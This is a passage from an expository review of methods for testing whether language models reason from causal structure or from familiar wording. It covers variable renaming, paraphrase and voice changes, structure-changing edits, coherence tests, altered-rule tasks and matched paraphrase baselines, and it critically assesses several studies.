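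As a control, they repeated the test on CLadder questions whose variables already had invented names. The average change in accuracy was close to zero. If placeholders simply made questions harder to read, accuracy should have fallen here too.

On the other two benchmarks the falls were much larger:

| | CLadder, interventional | CRASS | e-CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 61.8% → 54.2% | 74.8% → 47.8% | 68.3% → 57.2% |
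| Nine larger models | 64.2% → 57.5% | 91.6% → 62.0% | 81.1% → 63.0% |

The small-model averages for CRASS and e-CARE leave out Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the same answer to every question. Thirty-nine of the 40 remaining combinations of model and benchmark showed a fall. Yu and Zhou calculate that the odds of this happening by chance are less than one in ten billion. Their calculation assumes the 40 results are independent, but the models answered the same questions and several belong to the same family.

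Three other ways of prompting the small models reduced the gap but barely improved accuracy on the renamed questions. Having the models fill in a form with the causal graph, the type of question and the intervention cut the gap from 7.0 to 3.8 points, mainly because accuracy on the original questions fell. Showing them five solved examples cut it to 1.4 points, again partly because original accuracy fell. Qwen2.5-14B was the exception: with the examples, it got 72.2% of the renamed questions right, more than it had managed on the originals without them. With CausalCoT, a four-step prompt from CLadder's creators, nearly half of the replies had no usable answer. Yu and Zhou conclude that CausalCoT doesn't suit models of this size, but they cut replies off after 256 tokens, which may not be enough for four steps.

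DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason at length before answering, showed smaller falls of 3.2 points on CLadder, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE. About 20% of its replies contained no usable answer, but the falls remained whether Yu and Zhou counted those replies as wrong or left them out.

They limit their claim to standard prompting without examples and leave open what training or better prompts might achieve. They tested no proprietary models, examined question types and stories only on CLadder, and acknowledge that renaming sometimes produced awkward grammar. Within those limits, they find "little evidence of structural causal reasoning" once the familiar words are removed.

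### Does the conclusion follow?

Yu and Zhou take the unchanged accuracy on observational questions as evidence that renaming did not make questions harder in general. But accuracy on those questions was only 50.8% before renaming, so renaming could have lowered it by at most 0.8 points unless it made the models worse than guessing (a *floor effect*).

The control with invented words has the same weakness. Of the five small models, Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" to every interventional question in that set and Mistral-7B answered "yes" to 92% of them. The other three varied their answers but scored near chance. Prompt-prior reliance predicts a zero gap, since invented names create no expectations for renaming to remove. But models that were guessing would also show a zero gap, even if renaming made the questions harder to read.

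Floor effects complicate the comparison between question types too. Questions about the average effect lost the most points, but they started furthest above chance. They lost about half of that margin, whereas the collider questions lost nine tenths of theirs.

When a model's starting score is low, one option is to count only the items it solved in their original form. Hao and colleagues do this and find that the median model fails 40% of those problems after a renaming. This works for competition problems because they are hard to get right by luck. On yes/no questions, a model that guesses will get half of its originally correct items wrong after any edit, or even if the question is repeated unchanged. For such questions, it is better to choose items on which models start well above chance.

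A more basic problem with CRASS and e-CARE is that replacing every noun can remove the information needed to answer. A CRASS-type question might be, "A man drops a glass on a stone floor. What would have happened if he had dropped a cushion?" With placeholders, it becomes a question about dropping an X5 instead of an X2, and nobody could say whether anything would break. Other questions can still be answered, because the answer to "What if she had not opened the X2?" can follow from the verb. This may be why the larger models still got 62% of CRASS right. The large falls in accuracy on these two benchmarks are therefore poor evidence about causal structure, since the prompts never stated one and the renaming removed the knowledge needed to infer it.

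The CLadder renamings have faults as well. Yu and Zhou print three examples of questions that a model got right before renaming and wrong afterwards. In one, the original asks whether taking all the assigned drugs will increase the chance of freckles. In the renamed version, the data use X3 for freckles, but the question asks about the chance of X2, which had replaced the word "treatment". If the model saw the text as printed, it was asked a different question, which could not be answered from the numbers given.

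The same example also leaves out a causal assumption, which is harder to notice. Of the patients assigned the treatment, 29% have freckles, against 30% of the others, and 59% take all their assigned drugs, against 18%. The expected answer, "no", follows if assignment affects freckles only by getting people to take the drugs. The effect of taking them is then −0.01 / 0.41, a reduction of about 2.4 percentage points. But neither printed version states that assumption or gives a causal graph. A reader who knows how drug trials work can supply the assumption from the original wording but not from "patients assigned the X1 X2", so the rewording removes information about the causal structure.

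In another example, the data describe people who "drink coffee" but the question asks about "X2 coffee", because the software replaced "drinking" but not "drink". Most people could probably still work out what this means. Before the edit, the model gave the right answer with a confidence of 1.000. Afterwards, it gave the wrong one with a confidence of 0.547. We would expect this drop to near indifference whether the edit had removed a helpful association or made the question hard to read.

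Yu and Zhou chose these examples because the model's confidence fell furthest on them, so they may be worse than average. Their mathematical guarantee that renaming preserves the problem applies to questions generated afresh from the causal model, but the procedure they describe replaces words in finished text. They argue that awkward grammar can't be the main cause of the falls in confidence, because the falls vary with question type and story and disappear on invented words. Floor effects weaken two of those comparisons. The falls could also vary between stories partly because some terms, such as "vaccine", are easier to replace cleanly than others, such as "drinking coffee".

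A follow-up paper, *Vernier* (Yu, 2026), provides some evidence in the other direction. Yu trained several models on 1,500 CLadder questions in both their original and renamed forms, then tested them on 200 new ones. Accuracy on renamed questions rose from 54.5% to 89.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 51.5% to about 95% for Llama-3.1-8B. Most renamed questions must therefore still contain enough information to identify the expected answer, although the models may have learned regularities in how CLadder builds its questions. Training Qwen2.5-7B on CLadder left about two thirds of the gap on CRASS and about nine tenths on e-CARE, as one would expect if renaming removed some of the necessary information from those questions. Yu also found that the gap before training was small on larger samples of CLadder, with confidence intervals that included zero. However, those samples were not limited to interventional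 questions, and the average fall across all three levels in the original study was only about 3 points.

The design has two other gaps, discussed later. The models had no space to write out their reasoning before answering, and Yu and Zhou did not measure how much a harmless paraphrase would have lowered accuracy.

Renaming the variables lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points for thirteen of fourteen models when they had to answer interventional CLadder questions in a single token. Accuracy on the questions about the average effect was well above chance before the renaming, so the fall there is real, and the models' answers to those questions must have depended on more than the numbers. It is unclear how much of the fall came from losing helpful associations and how much from damage to the questions. CLadder's anti-commonsensical stories, which Yu and Zhou did not use, could help separate the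 two. On those conflict items, renaming should raise accuracy if the models were relying on the familiar words, but not if it only damaged the questions.

### Graded rewordings of arithmetic problems

Golsefid's arithmetic test largely avoids floor effects, because the answers are numbers, which a model can hardly guess, and the four models she tested scored between 72% and 98% on the unchanged problems. She used the 100 school problems behind GSM-Symbolic, an earlier benchmark, and changed each in several ways at up to five levels of severity. Her software assigned most changes to a level by measuring how much of the text differed from the original, regardless of the level she had requested.

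The accuracies below are weighted by the amount of text changed, so heavier edits count for more. The top row is ordinary accuracy on the unchanged problems.

| | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98% | 94% | 89% | 72% |
| Paraphrase | 97% | 92% | 87% | 69% |
| Misspellings and other noise | 99% | 94% | 85% | 47% |
| Formatting | 99% | 95% | 81% | 73% |
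| Irrelevant sentences | 97% | 95% | 68% | 73% |
| On-topic padding | 99% | 93% | 65% | 78% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87% | 74% | 69% | 56% |

The two stronger models withstood every kind of surface change. Paraphrasing lowered no model's score by more than about 4 points, even though the heaviest paraphrases replaced much of the wording. The other two models had specific weaknesses. Irrelevant sentences lowered gpt-4o-mini's score by 21 points but did not affect phi4-mini, the weaker of the two overall, which lost 25 points when words were misspelled. An average over all kinds of change would have hidden these differences.

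Conflicting instructions hurt all four models, but they may well change the problem. The added text ranges from mild hints to commands such as "you must" or "ignore", and a model that obeys a command to use a different operation has arguably answered the question it was given. Golsefid also included problems altered to have no answer. These test whether a model notices that no answer exists, and they account for much of the decline in her overall results at the highest level.

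Stable answers to these rewordings are weaker evidence of reasoning than they look. The problems come from a public data set released in 2021, and every rewording keeps the original numbers and answer, so a model that had memorised the answer to a problem could give it however the problem was phrased. The paraphrases also keep the everyday setting that Caliper's placeholders remove, so the two results don't conflict. Golsefid notes that she used language models to check the rewordings and did not compare their judgments with those of humans.

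### Active and passive questions

Changing a question from active to passive alters few words, and the new version needs little checking. Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, used this change to test whether nine models answered consistently. They took 276 cause–effect pairs from online arguments about climate change and asked each model for the steps in between, such as excessive rainfall between climate change and flooding. This gave 83,688 links. For each link, the model then answered yes or no to "Does A cause B?" and "Is B caused by A?".

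Disagreement between the two forms ranged from 0.09 to 0.24 on two measures, one of which is the share of links where the answers differed. When Allein and colleagues reversed the links and asked whether B causes A, disagreement rose to 0.25–0.51. They conclude that the models partly judge causation by position, treating whatever comes first as the cause.

Some reversed links are true. For example, pollution harms trees, and the loss of trees can lead to soil erosion that pollutes rivers. Allein and colleagues acknowledge that a "yes" to a reversed question is not always a mistake. But the right answer should be the same in both voices, so the inconsistency is still an error.

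The contrast between forward and reversed links is harder to interpret, because disagreement depends on how often a model answers "yes". A model that answered "yes" at random 90% of the time would contradict itself on 18% of links (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), compared with 50% for a model that did so half the time. The models in the study answered "yes" to most forward links and about half of the reversed ones, so random answers at those rates would produce a similar contrast. Allein and colleagues also ran each question only once, so some of the disagreement might have appeared even if they had repeated the same wording.

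Even switching from active to passive voice may slightly change a question's meaning. "Does climate change cause flooding?" is about whether it ever does, while "Is flooding caused by climate change?" can sound like a question about flooding in general, and a careful reader might answer no. The medicine problem is less affected because its numbers determine whether taking the medicine raises the chance of recovery in either voice. The passive also puts the effect first, so a changed answer could come from the grammar or from the order. Comparing the active and passive versions with a third, "Consider recovery. Does taking the medicine make it more likely?", which is active but puts the effect first, would show which of the two matters.

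## Changing the causal structure and setting it against the wording

A model that always answers "yes" gives stable answers to rewordings, so stability alone does not show that a model works from the causal structure. The model must also change its answer when a change in the problem requires it. A *structure-changing edit* alters the causal structure or the question so that the correct answer changes, while changing the frame as little as possible. These edits are most informative on conflict items, where the frame suggests a wrong answer, so the first step is to identify which answer the frame suggests.

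### Measuring what the frame suggests

The simplest way is to keep the cover story and the question but delete the numbers: "Some patients at a clinic take a medicine. Would recovery be more common if everyone took it than if nobody did? Answer yes or no." The researcher asks this many times, in several wordings, and records the share of "yes" answers.

In the additive formula for a model that uses both frame and structure, deleting the numbers removes the structure term and leaves b + w_f·f. Suppose the model outputs "yes" 88% of the time for the medicine story and 12% of the time for the fumes story, which gives logits of about 2 and −2. Their average is b, the general tendency towards "yes", and half their difference is w_f, the weight of the frame, so b = 0 and w_f = 2. If the rates were 95% and 50%, the logits would be about 3 and 0, and b and w_f would both be 1.5. The fumes story would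 then only cancel the general tendency towards "yes", and the original fumes item would be a much weaker conflict than the researcher intended.

Deleting the data also changes the task. A careful model may reply that it can't tell, and the frame may have more influence when the model has no other information. The measurement therefore shows the direction of the frame's influence more reliably than its size.

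Zhu and Griffiths, in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, use a less direct method that psychologists developed for people. In their example, GPT-4 has to predict how long a 20-year-old man will live, and it says 65. A program then picks a random age between 1 and 65, say 51, and asks the same question about a man of that age. If the model now says 78, the program picks an age between 1 and 78, and so on. Each round has two steps:

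estimate *h* drawn from p(*h* | *d*) ∝ p(*d* | *h*) · p(*h*), then new data *d* drawn from p(*d* | *h*)

Here *h* is the lifespan and *d* is the age. If the estimates already followed the model's prior, p(*h*), drawing an age for each one would produce pairs that follow the model's joint distribution of lifespan and age. Inferring each lifespan again from its age would redraw the lifespan but leave that distribution unchanged, so the estimates would still follow the prior. From any other starting point, the initial value matters less with each round, until the estimates follow the prior.

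Zhu and Griffiths applied this method to causal strength, using a story about proteins that switch genes on. A background cause produces the effect with probability w₀, and the protein independently produces it with probability w₁, so the effect occurs with probability 1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁) when the protein is present. If w₀ is 0.3 and w₁ is 0.7, that probability is 0.79, compared with 0.3 without the protein. GPT-4 saw results for 16 DNA fragments with the protein and 16 without, and estimated both strengths. The program then used those estimates to generate the results for the next round. Over 100 chains of 12 rounds, the estimates settled by the seventh round, or by the eighth when the protein prevented the effect. The resulting priors broadly resembled those of people in an earlier experiment, who expected the candidate cause to be strong and had no clear expectation about the background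 cause.

A similar chain would work for the medicine if the prompt said that patients took it at random. But the proof assumes that the model updates by Bayes' rule and samples its replies accordingly. Zhu and Griffiths cite Xie and colleagues' theory in support of this assumption, but Falck and colleagues' experiments count against it. If the estimates settle down, the chain has a stable distribution, but that distribution need not be the prior. The method also needs 1,200 replies for one story. To choose frames, we need only the direction of the expectation, so the question without numbers is usually enough. Chains are more useful when a model declines to answer without data or when the size of the expected effect matters.

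### Building and editing the items

The researcher can then keep the frames with a clear prior, for example those that get at least 80% or at most 20% "yes" answers, and combine each with both the original and the reversed structure. This gives the congruent and conflict items whose predicted answers differ between the two accounts. The labels apply to the model that was measured, since a story that suggests harm to one model may suggest little to another. It is safer to measure the prior with one set of wordings and run the test with another, because some frames will have extreme scores by chance.

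A researcher can edit one causal link, one number or the question. Each edit below changes the right answer from "yes" to "no". In the first, Z is low blood pressure instead of severe illness, because low blood pressure can plausibly be either a cause or an effect of taking the medicine.

| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One link | Low blood pressure makes patients more likely to take the medicine | Taking the medicine makes low blood pressure more likely |
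| One number | 90% of mildly ill patients who take the medicine recover | 50% of mildly ill patients who take the medicine recover |
| The question | Would recovery be more common if everyone took the medicine than if nobody did? | Was recovery more common among patients who took the medicine than among those who did not? |

The first edit reverses an arrow without changing a single observed frequency. Half the patients have low blood pressure, half take the medicine, and the two groups overlap by 80%, so it is equally true that 80% of patients with low blood pressure take the medicine and that 80% of takers have low blood pressure. If the medicine causes the low blood pressure, there is no confounder left, and treating everyone or nobody produces the recovery rates already observed among takers and non-takers, 0.50 and 0.70. A model that follows the frame will say "yes" before and after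 the edit, and one that relies on the association will say "no" both times. Only a model that takes account of the arrow's direction will change its answer. (Both prompts have to say that there are no other common causes.)

The second edit lowers the recovery rate under universal treatment to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45, against 0.55 without treatment. It changes one digit and keeps the gap at ten points, but it makes the problem harder. Before the edit, the medicine helped both groups, so the model could get the right answer from either group alone. After the edit, the medicine helps severely ill patients and harms mildly ill ones, so the model has to weigh the two effects. The reversed version, which swaps the numbers within each group, avoids this added difficulty but changes four numbers.

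A structure-changing edit should alter about as much text as the rewording it is compared with. If the edit replaces twenty words and the rewording replaces two, a model that reacts to any change in the text will appear to track the structure. A fair comparison for the one-number edit is a change to a number that doesn't matter, such as giving the clinic 50 beds instead of 40.

### Asking several questions about one problem

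A *coherence test* asks several questions about the same problem and checks whether any single causal model could produce all the answers. Suppose a model answers four questions about the original medicine problem as follows:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the medicine make a severely ill patient more likely to recover? | Yes |
| Does it make a mildly ill patient more likely to recover? | Yes |
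| Does it change how ill patients were before they took it? | No |
| Would recovery be more common if everyone took it than if nobody did? | No |

Three of the four answers are right, but no causal model fits them all. Let q be the share of patients who are severely ill. The third answer means that q is the same whether everyone takes the medicine or nobody does. The difference in the overall recovery rate is then

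q × (gain for the severely ill) + (1 − q) × (gain for the mildly ill)

Both gains are positive according to the first two answers, so the total can't be zero or negative. This argument doesn't use the numbers in the prompt, so it would apply even if the model had misread them all. The contradiction probably comes from the fourth answer, which would be right for the observational question.

Numerical answers allow stricter checks. If a model answers that half the patients take the medicine and that 50% of takers and 70% of non-takers recover, then to be consistent it must put the overall recovery rate at 60%. Its answer for the recovery rate if everyone took the medicine must lie between 25% and 75%. Patients who already take it would fare the same, so their recoveries would still contribute 25 percentage points, while the other half of the patients could contribute anywhere from 0 to 50.

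The researcher should ask each question in a fresh conversation, since a model that can see its earlier answers may adjust later ones to match. Some incoherence will come from ordinary mistakes. A model that gets each of the four questions wrong 10% of the time, independently, will contradict itself in about 8% of sets, and one that guesses will do so in only 12.5%. Because these rates are so close, a few yes/no questions are a weak test.

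Coherent answers can also be wrong. A model that has learned that medicines help will answer "yes", "yes", "no", "yes" to the original problem, and these answers are coherent and correct. It will give the same four answers to the reversed problem, where they are still coherent but three are wrong. Coherence tests therefore also need edits that change the causal structure.

### Keeping the evidence and changing the question

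Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, tested models with 49 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair present the same evidence word for word, but each asks how it bears on a different causal claim. The evidence favours or challenges one claim and doesn't address the other. A model gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both prompts correctly, so it can't succeed by reacting to whether the evidence sounds good or bad.

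In one pair, researchers send randomly chosen households letters reminding them to install a smart electricity meter, and use the letters to estimate the meters' effect on electricity use. This works only if the letters affect electricity use only through the meters. But the letters also contain energy-saving tips, and the letters cut electricity use by 4.6% in households that couldn't install a meter. This result is evidence against the claim that the tips have no effect of their own, but it doesn't address a second claim, that the letters have no material effect on electricity use through prompting landlords to renovate.

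Two people independently labelled the 98 prompts and agreed on 95 of them. Qwen2.5-7B got both prompts right in only 4 of the 49 pairs when Kong and Li took the highest-scoring of the four permitted answers as its answer. Choosing at random among the four would get about three pairs right.

The paper's main results, 18 to 21 pairs for three small models, come from a simple classifier rather than the models' answers. Kong and Li trained the classifier on 144 other prompts to predict the right label from a model's internal state after the model had processed the prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B the classifier recovered 21 pairs, which suggests the model's internal state contains relevant information that its answers don't reflect. Kong and Li say their analysis doesn't show whether the model uses this information when it generates an answer.

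Kong and Li also replaced the evidence with a note that it had been omitted. The classifier then recovered no pairs, and its accuracy, averaged over the three correct labels, fell from 0.66 to 0.32, about what always guessing the same label would give. The wording of the claims alone therefore did not reveal the labels. But the edits are larger than the design suggests. In the smart-meter pair, the claim, the condition and the background description all change, and only the condition that the evidence addresses mentions conservation tips. A method that checked whether the evidence and the condition share a phrase could get this pair right with little causal reasoning. Kong and Li also tried classifiers based on the words of the prompt. These recovered at most four pairs, but they did not directly compare one part of a prompt with another.

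### Giving familiar tasks new rules

A larger body of work changes the rules of a task instead of the causal structure of a story. It goes back to *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which altered the usual conditions of 11 tasks that language models did well but kept the general method of solution. The altered tasks included adding in base 9, running a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and drawing conclusions from premises that contradict common sense. The paper calls these "counterfactual tasks", using "counterfactual" in a different sense from Pearl's.

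Addition shows how such a task creates conflict items. In base 9, 15 + 16 is 32, because 5 + 6 is one nine plus two. A model that uses base 10 will answer 31. But 12 + 13 is 25 in both bases, so a correct answer to that sum doesn't show which rule the model followed.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 scored above chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially lower than on the usual versions. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures specific to the familiar conditions. This corresponds to a model with positive weights on both structure and frame.

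More recently, *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced PLSemanticsBench, a test built from a small programming language resembling C. The prompt contains the language's complete rules and a program, and the model has to give the final value of every variable. In one altered version, familiar operators swap meanings: plus with minus, "less than" with "greater than", "and" with "or". In another, symbols from the rarely seen Caucasian Albanian script, defined only in the rules, replace the familiar operators.

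One of the human-written programs adds up the even numbers from 3 to 8. Its loop starts with `i` at 3 and runs while `i <= r`, where `r` is 8. The sum is 18 under the usual rules, but under the swapped rules `<=` means "greater than or equal to", so the condition fails at once and the sum stays at 0.

Thimmaiah and colleagues tested 11 models and stated the rules in two formal notations, K and small-step semantics. Small-step semantics divides each operation into finer steps. The table shows the percentage of human-written programs for which selected models got every variable right, with K first and small-step second.

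| Model | Usual rules | New symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning step by step | 78 / 65 | 38 / 27 | 2 / 3 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, reasoning step by step | 75 / 77 | 56 / 48 | 3 / 2 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 / 98 | 82 / 86 | 71 / 7 |
| o3-mini | 100 / 100 | 84 / 95 | 41 / 63 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 / 100 | 94 / 99 | 79 / 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 99 | 94 / 100 | 97 / 98 |

For most models, swapping the meanings of familiar symbols hurt performance far more than introducing new symbols. Both versions require a model to look up unfamiliar rules, but only in the swapped version do those rules conflict with meanings it already knows. The difference is good evidence that those meanings influenced the answers. A count of how many wrong answers were exactly what the usual rules would give, such as 18 for the sum above, would make the evidence stronger.

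Gemini 2.5 Pro lost almost no accuracy, so a model can apply stated rules even when they contradict familiar ones. QwQ 32B got 71% of the swapped programs right with the rules in K, but 7% with the same rules in small-step form. If a researcher had used only one notation, their conclusion about QwQ 32B would have depended heavily on which one they chose.

On much longer, randomly generated programs, even Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 69% of programs right under the usual rules to 26% (K) or 39% (small-step) under swapped ones. The additive formula would predict this, since the influence of familiar meanings can stay hidden until the problem itself becomes hard. But the scoring exaggerates the fall, because one mistake makes the whole program wrong. A model that lapsed into the old meaning on average once every 200 steps would get about 90% of 20-step programs right but only 39% of 190-step ones,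 which are roughly the typical lengths in the two sets. Gemini still got 71% of the individual variables right on the long programs with swapped small-step rules.

GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and later models may do better. These problems are not causal, but like causal ones, they test whether a rule in the prompt overrides what a model learned in training.

### Are altered rules simply harder?

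The main objection to altered-rule tasks is that the new rules may be harder to apply as well as unfamiliar. If so, a fall in accuracy would not show that the model had relied on the familiar rules.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) make this case for letter puzzles in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. In a typical puzzle, one string changes into another, and the solver must make the same change to a third. With an alphabet that begins x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, n, "x y l k" might become "x y l w", and "b f z t" should then become "b f z n". GPT-4 did worse than people on such puzzles, and two groups of critics had taken similar results to mean that its success with the ordinary alphabet depended on similarity to its training data. Webb and colleagues reply that a shuffled alphabet also requires the solver to work out each letter's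 position, and language models are known to count badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used mainly to find the positions, it did about as well as people.

But the two conditions differed in more than counting. The prompt told GPT-4 to give only the answer when it worked without code, but not when it used code. With code, it usually reasoned at length, which might have helped by itself. The test with code also used fewer puzzles, 120 against 600. The experiment does show that failure on the altered task need not mean an inability to see analogies. It does not show how GPT-4 solved the ordinary version, where it may have memorised the order of the letters.

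One reply to the objection is to check that the model understood the new rule. Wu and colleagues paired each task with a much simpler question about the new conditions. For base 9 they asked which number comes next, since a model that understands the rule will follow 8 with 10. For chess they asked where the knights and bishops start. Thimmaiah and colleagues had models match single rules to descriptions in plain English, with five options each time. Most models were almost perfect on the usual, swapped and new-symbol rules, and the weakest results were around 80–90%. Misreading the notation therefore explains little of GPT-4o-mini's fall from 78% to 2%. But passing such a check doesn't show that a model can apply a new rule twenty times in a row as easily as a familiar one.

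The other reply is to use comparison items of equal length and difficulty. Wu and colleagues chose number bases with this in mind. In PLSemanticsBench, the usual and swapped programs have the same median length, 81 tokens for the human-written ones. Programs with new symbols are longer, at 142, because the tokeniser splits rare characters into several tokens. When Thimmaiah and colleagues used symbols that took one token each, GPT-4o-mini did no better. They tested only that model, and the check is not very precise, because the model's step-by-step score with the original symbols and K rules was 18%, well below the 38% in the main results for the same condition.

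Swapping the operators changes what a program does, so it can change the program's difficulty even when the length stays the same. The program that adds even numbers becomes easier because its loop never runs, while others may become harder. Thimmaiah and colleagues also asked models to name the rules needed to execute a single statement, which removes most of the difficulty of tracking a long calculation. On this task, with the K rules, swapping lowered o3-mini's score from 93% to 65%, GPT-5-mini's from 92% to 83%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 99% to 98%. Long calculations therefore can't fully explain the losses.

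The design of the medicine and fumes items controls for differences in difficulty between the causal structures. The original and reversed structures both require four multiplications and two additions, and both give a difference of ten points. If one structure were still harder, the comparison between congruent and conflict items would remain fair, because each group contains one original and one reversed item. For example, if the reversed structure lowered accuracy by ten points in either frame, average accuracy would fall by five points in each group, and the gap between the groups would stay the same. Altered-rule tasks usually lack this control, because the familiar rule always appears in the easy condition and the unfamiliar one in the hard condition.

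## Telling a framing effect from general sensitivity to wording

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 exam questions about diagnosis, after removing questions for which gender matters medically. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. It changed its answer to 14.1% when they left the gender alone and reworded part of one sentence instead, so the 14.9% figure on its own doesn't show gender bias.

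The difference of 0.8 points could easily be chance (p = 0.27). The p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a true excess of three points would also fit the data. A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after rewording, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). So gender may well have had some effect, but most of the changes would probably have happened after any edit of that size.

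The same doubt applies to the medicine problem. A model that changes its answer when solvent fumes replace the medicine might also change it when "drug" replaces "medicine". Yu and Zhou did not compare these two kinds of edit in Caliper. *Framing Matters* (2026) measures how far various framings move a model's response and tests whether the average distance is greater than zero. It was for every framing (p < 0.001). But a distance can't be negative, so almost any edit would give a significant result with enough items.

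### Why an edit changes more than its target

Yang and colleagues describe every textual edit as a *compound treatment*, a term from causal inference for an intervention that changes several things at once. There are many ways to write that a patient is female, and they differ in words, grammar and sentence length. Attributing a change in the model's output to gender assumes that all these versions would have the same effect, which is often false for language models.

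Replacing "the patient takes the medicine" with "the worker breathes solvent fumes" changes the answer the story suggests. It also changes how common the words are, how many tokens the prompt has and what sort of document it resembles. Any of these changes might alter the model's answer.

One remedy is to define the edit so narrowly that only one version exists. Another is to try many versions and show that they give the same result. Yang and colleagues instead measured how much the answers changed under rewording that preserves meaning, then checked whether the edit under test changed them more. For causal items, a researcher can combine the last two approaches by writing several stories about harmful exposures and several paraphrases of each.

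It is hard to guarantee that a paraphrase preserves meaning. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that if two paraphrases can legitimately be read differently, different answers to them are not evidence of failure. It therefore uses negation, whose correct effect is known in advance. The reversed medicine item has the same advantage. A paraphrase baseline instead estimates how much the answers move when nothing relevant has changed.

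### Matching the paraphrase to the edit

When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the tokens in a set of patient descriptions, Llama-3.1-8B changed about 6% of its answers on whether the patient could manage at home, and when they paraphrased 60%, it changed about 14%. Comparing a heavy edit with a light paraphrase would therefore make the edit look more meaningful than it is, and comparing a light edit with a heavy paraphrase could hide a real effect.

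Their *matched paraphrase baseline* deals with this item by item:

1. Count the tokens that the edit under test changes, as a share of the original prompt.
2. Ask a language model (they used GPT-5.2) to paraphrase the original, changing the same share and keeping the meaning.
3. Measure the result, report it back and ask again, up to 50 times, until the share is within half a percentage point of the target.
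4. If no attempt succeeds, keep the closest one that does not exceed the target.

In one 58-token patient message, the gender swap changed one token. The matching paraphrase changed "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache".

Matching worked almost perfectly for edits of up to 20% of the tokens. Above that, only 43 of 196 paraphrases were within the tolerance, and the rest changed too little. For example, one rewrite of the same 58-token message had 222 insertions, deletions and substitutions, and the closest paraphrase had 142.

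Changing the cover story from medicine to factory fumes replaces much of the text outside the numbers, and a paraphrase that replaced as much while keeping the clinic might read oddly. A more practical baseline would be a second story that creates the same expectation, such as one about patients who take up physiotherapy. Changing medicine to physiotherapy replaces about as many words as changing it to fumes, but the medicine and physiotherapy stories both suggest that the treatment helps. The researcher can check this by asking the model about each story without its numbers.

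Paraphrases can also change the meaning by accident. Yang and colleagues note that small changes in a medical description may shift its emphasis or make the patient sound less reliable. Some of the answer changes in the baseline are then justified, and they raise the baseline that the edit under test has to exceed. If the edit does not exceed it, the experiment has failed to distinguish the two kinds of edit, which is weaker than showing that the edit had no effect.

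### Measuring how far an answer moves

The *flip rate* is the share of items on which the answer changes after an edit. It is easy to understand, but it misses shifts in probability that do not change the answer. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, the model's most likely answer is still "yes", so the item does not count as a flip.

A *divergence* compares the probabilities directly. Let P be the model's probabilities for the possible answers before the edit and Q its probabilities afterwards. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

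KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) · log₂[P(k) / Q(k)]

where the sum runs over the answers k. It is zero if P and Q are the same and has no upper limit. It also changes if P and Q trade places. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) avoids both inconveniences by comparing each of them with their average, M:

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 1, when all the probability moves from one answer to another.

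Take the fall from 95% to 85%. P is (0.95, 0.05), Q is (0.85, 0.15) and M is (0.90, 0.10). The first divergence is 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.10) = 0.024. The second, calculated in the same way from Q, is 0.018. Their average is 0.021. Two other changes help to interpret this number:

| Probability of "yes" | Does the likeliest answer flip? | Change in log-odds | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
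| 95% → 85% | No | −1.2 | 0.021 |
| 55% → 45% | Yes | −0.4 | 0.007 |
| 85% → 95% | No | +1.2 | 0.021 |

Only one change counts as a flip, and it has the smallest divergence. A model that hovers around 50% will flip often under slight disturbances, while a confident model can shift considerably without flipping. But divergence measures only the amount of change, so the first and third rows have the same JSD although the answer moved in opposite directions.

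Calculating a divergence requires the probabilities of the answer tokens, which some providers, including Anthropic for its Claude models, do not release. These probabilities also mean little for open-ended replies. A researcher can estimate the probability of each answer by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers, but the estimate is imprecise. With 25 runs and a true probability of 80%, the standard error is 8 percentage points. Repeated runs are also needed for a model that writes out its reasoning first, because the probability of its final token depends on the reasoning it wrote in that run.

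### Testing the difference

Each item now has two divergences from the original prompt, one after the edit under test and one after the matched paraphrase. Yang and colleagues subtract the second from the first and test whether the average difference is above zero. Some items are unstable under any edit, and comparing each item with itself removes that instability from the comparison. For flip rates, they resample the items 1,000 times, keeping each item's two results together, and count how often the difference disappears.

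They checked the procedure with two controls. For the positive control, which should produce a large effect, they swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The 8-billion-parameter Llama changed 87% of its answers and the 70-billion-parameter one 96%, far above the paraphrase baseline. For the negative control, which should produce no effect, they made the patient a year older and asked the same question. On the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth showed a barely significant one (p = 0.046), which is not surprising across five tests.

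Both controls have counterparts in a causal test. Reversing the medicine item swaps 0.3 and 0.4, so a model that uses the numbers should change its answer when asked whether a severely ill patient is more likely to recover with the medicine. Its answer should not change when the clinic has 41 beds instead of 40. If the positive control fails, the model is probably not using the numbers, and the absence of an effect on the main question is uninformative.

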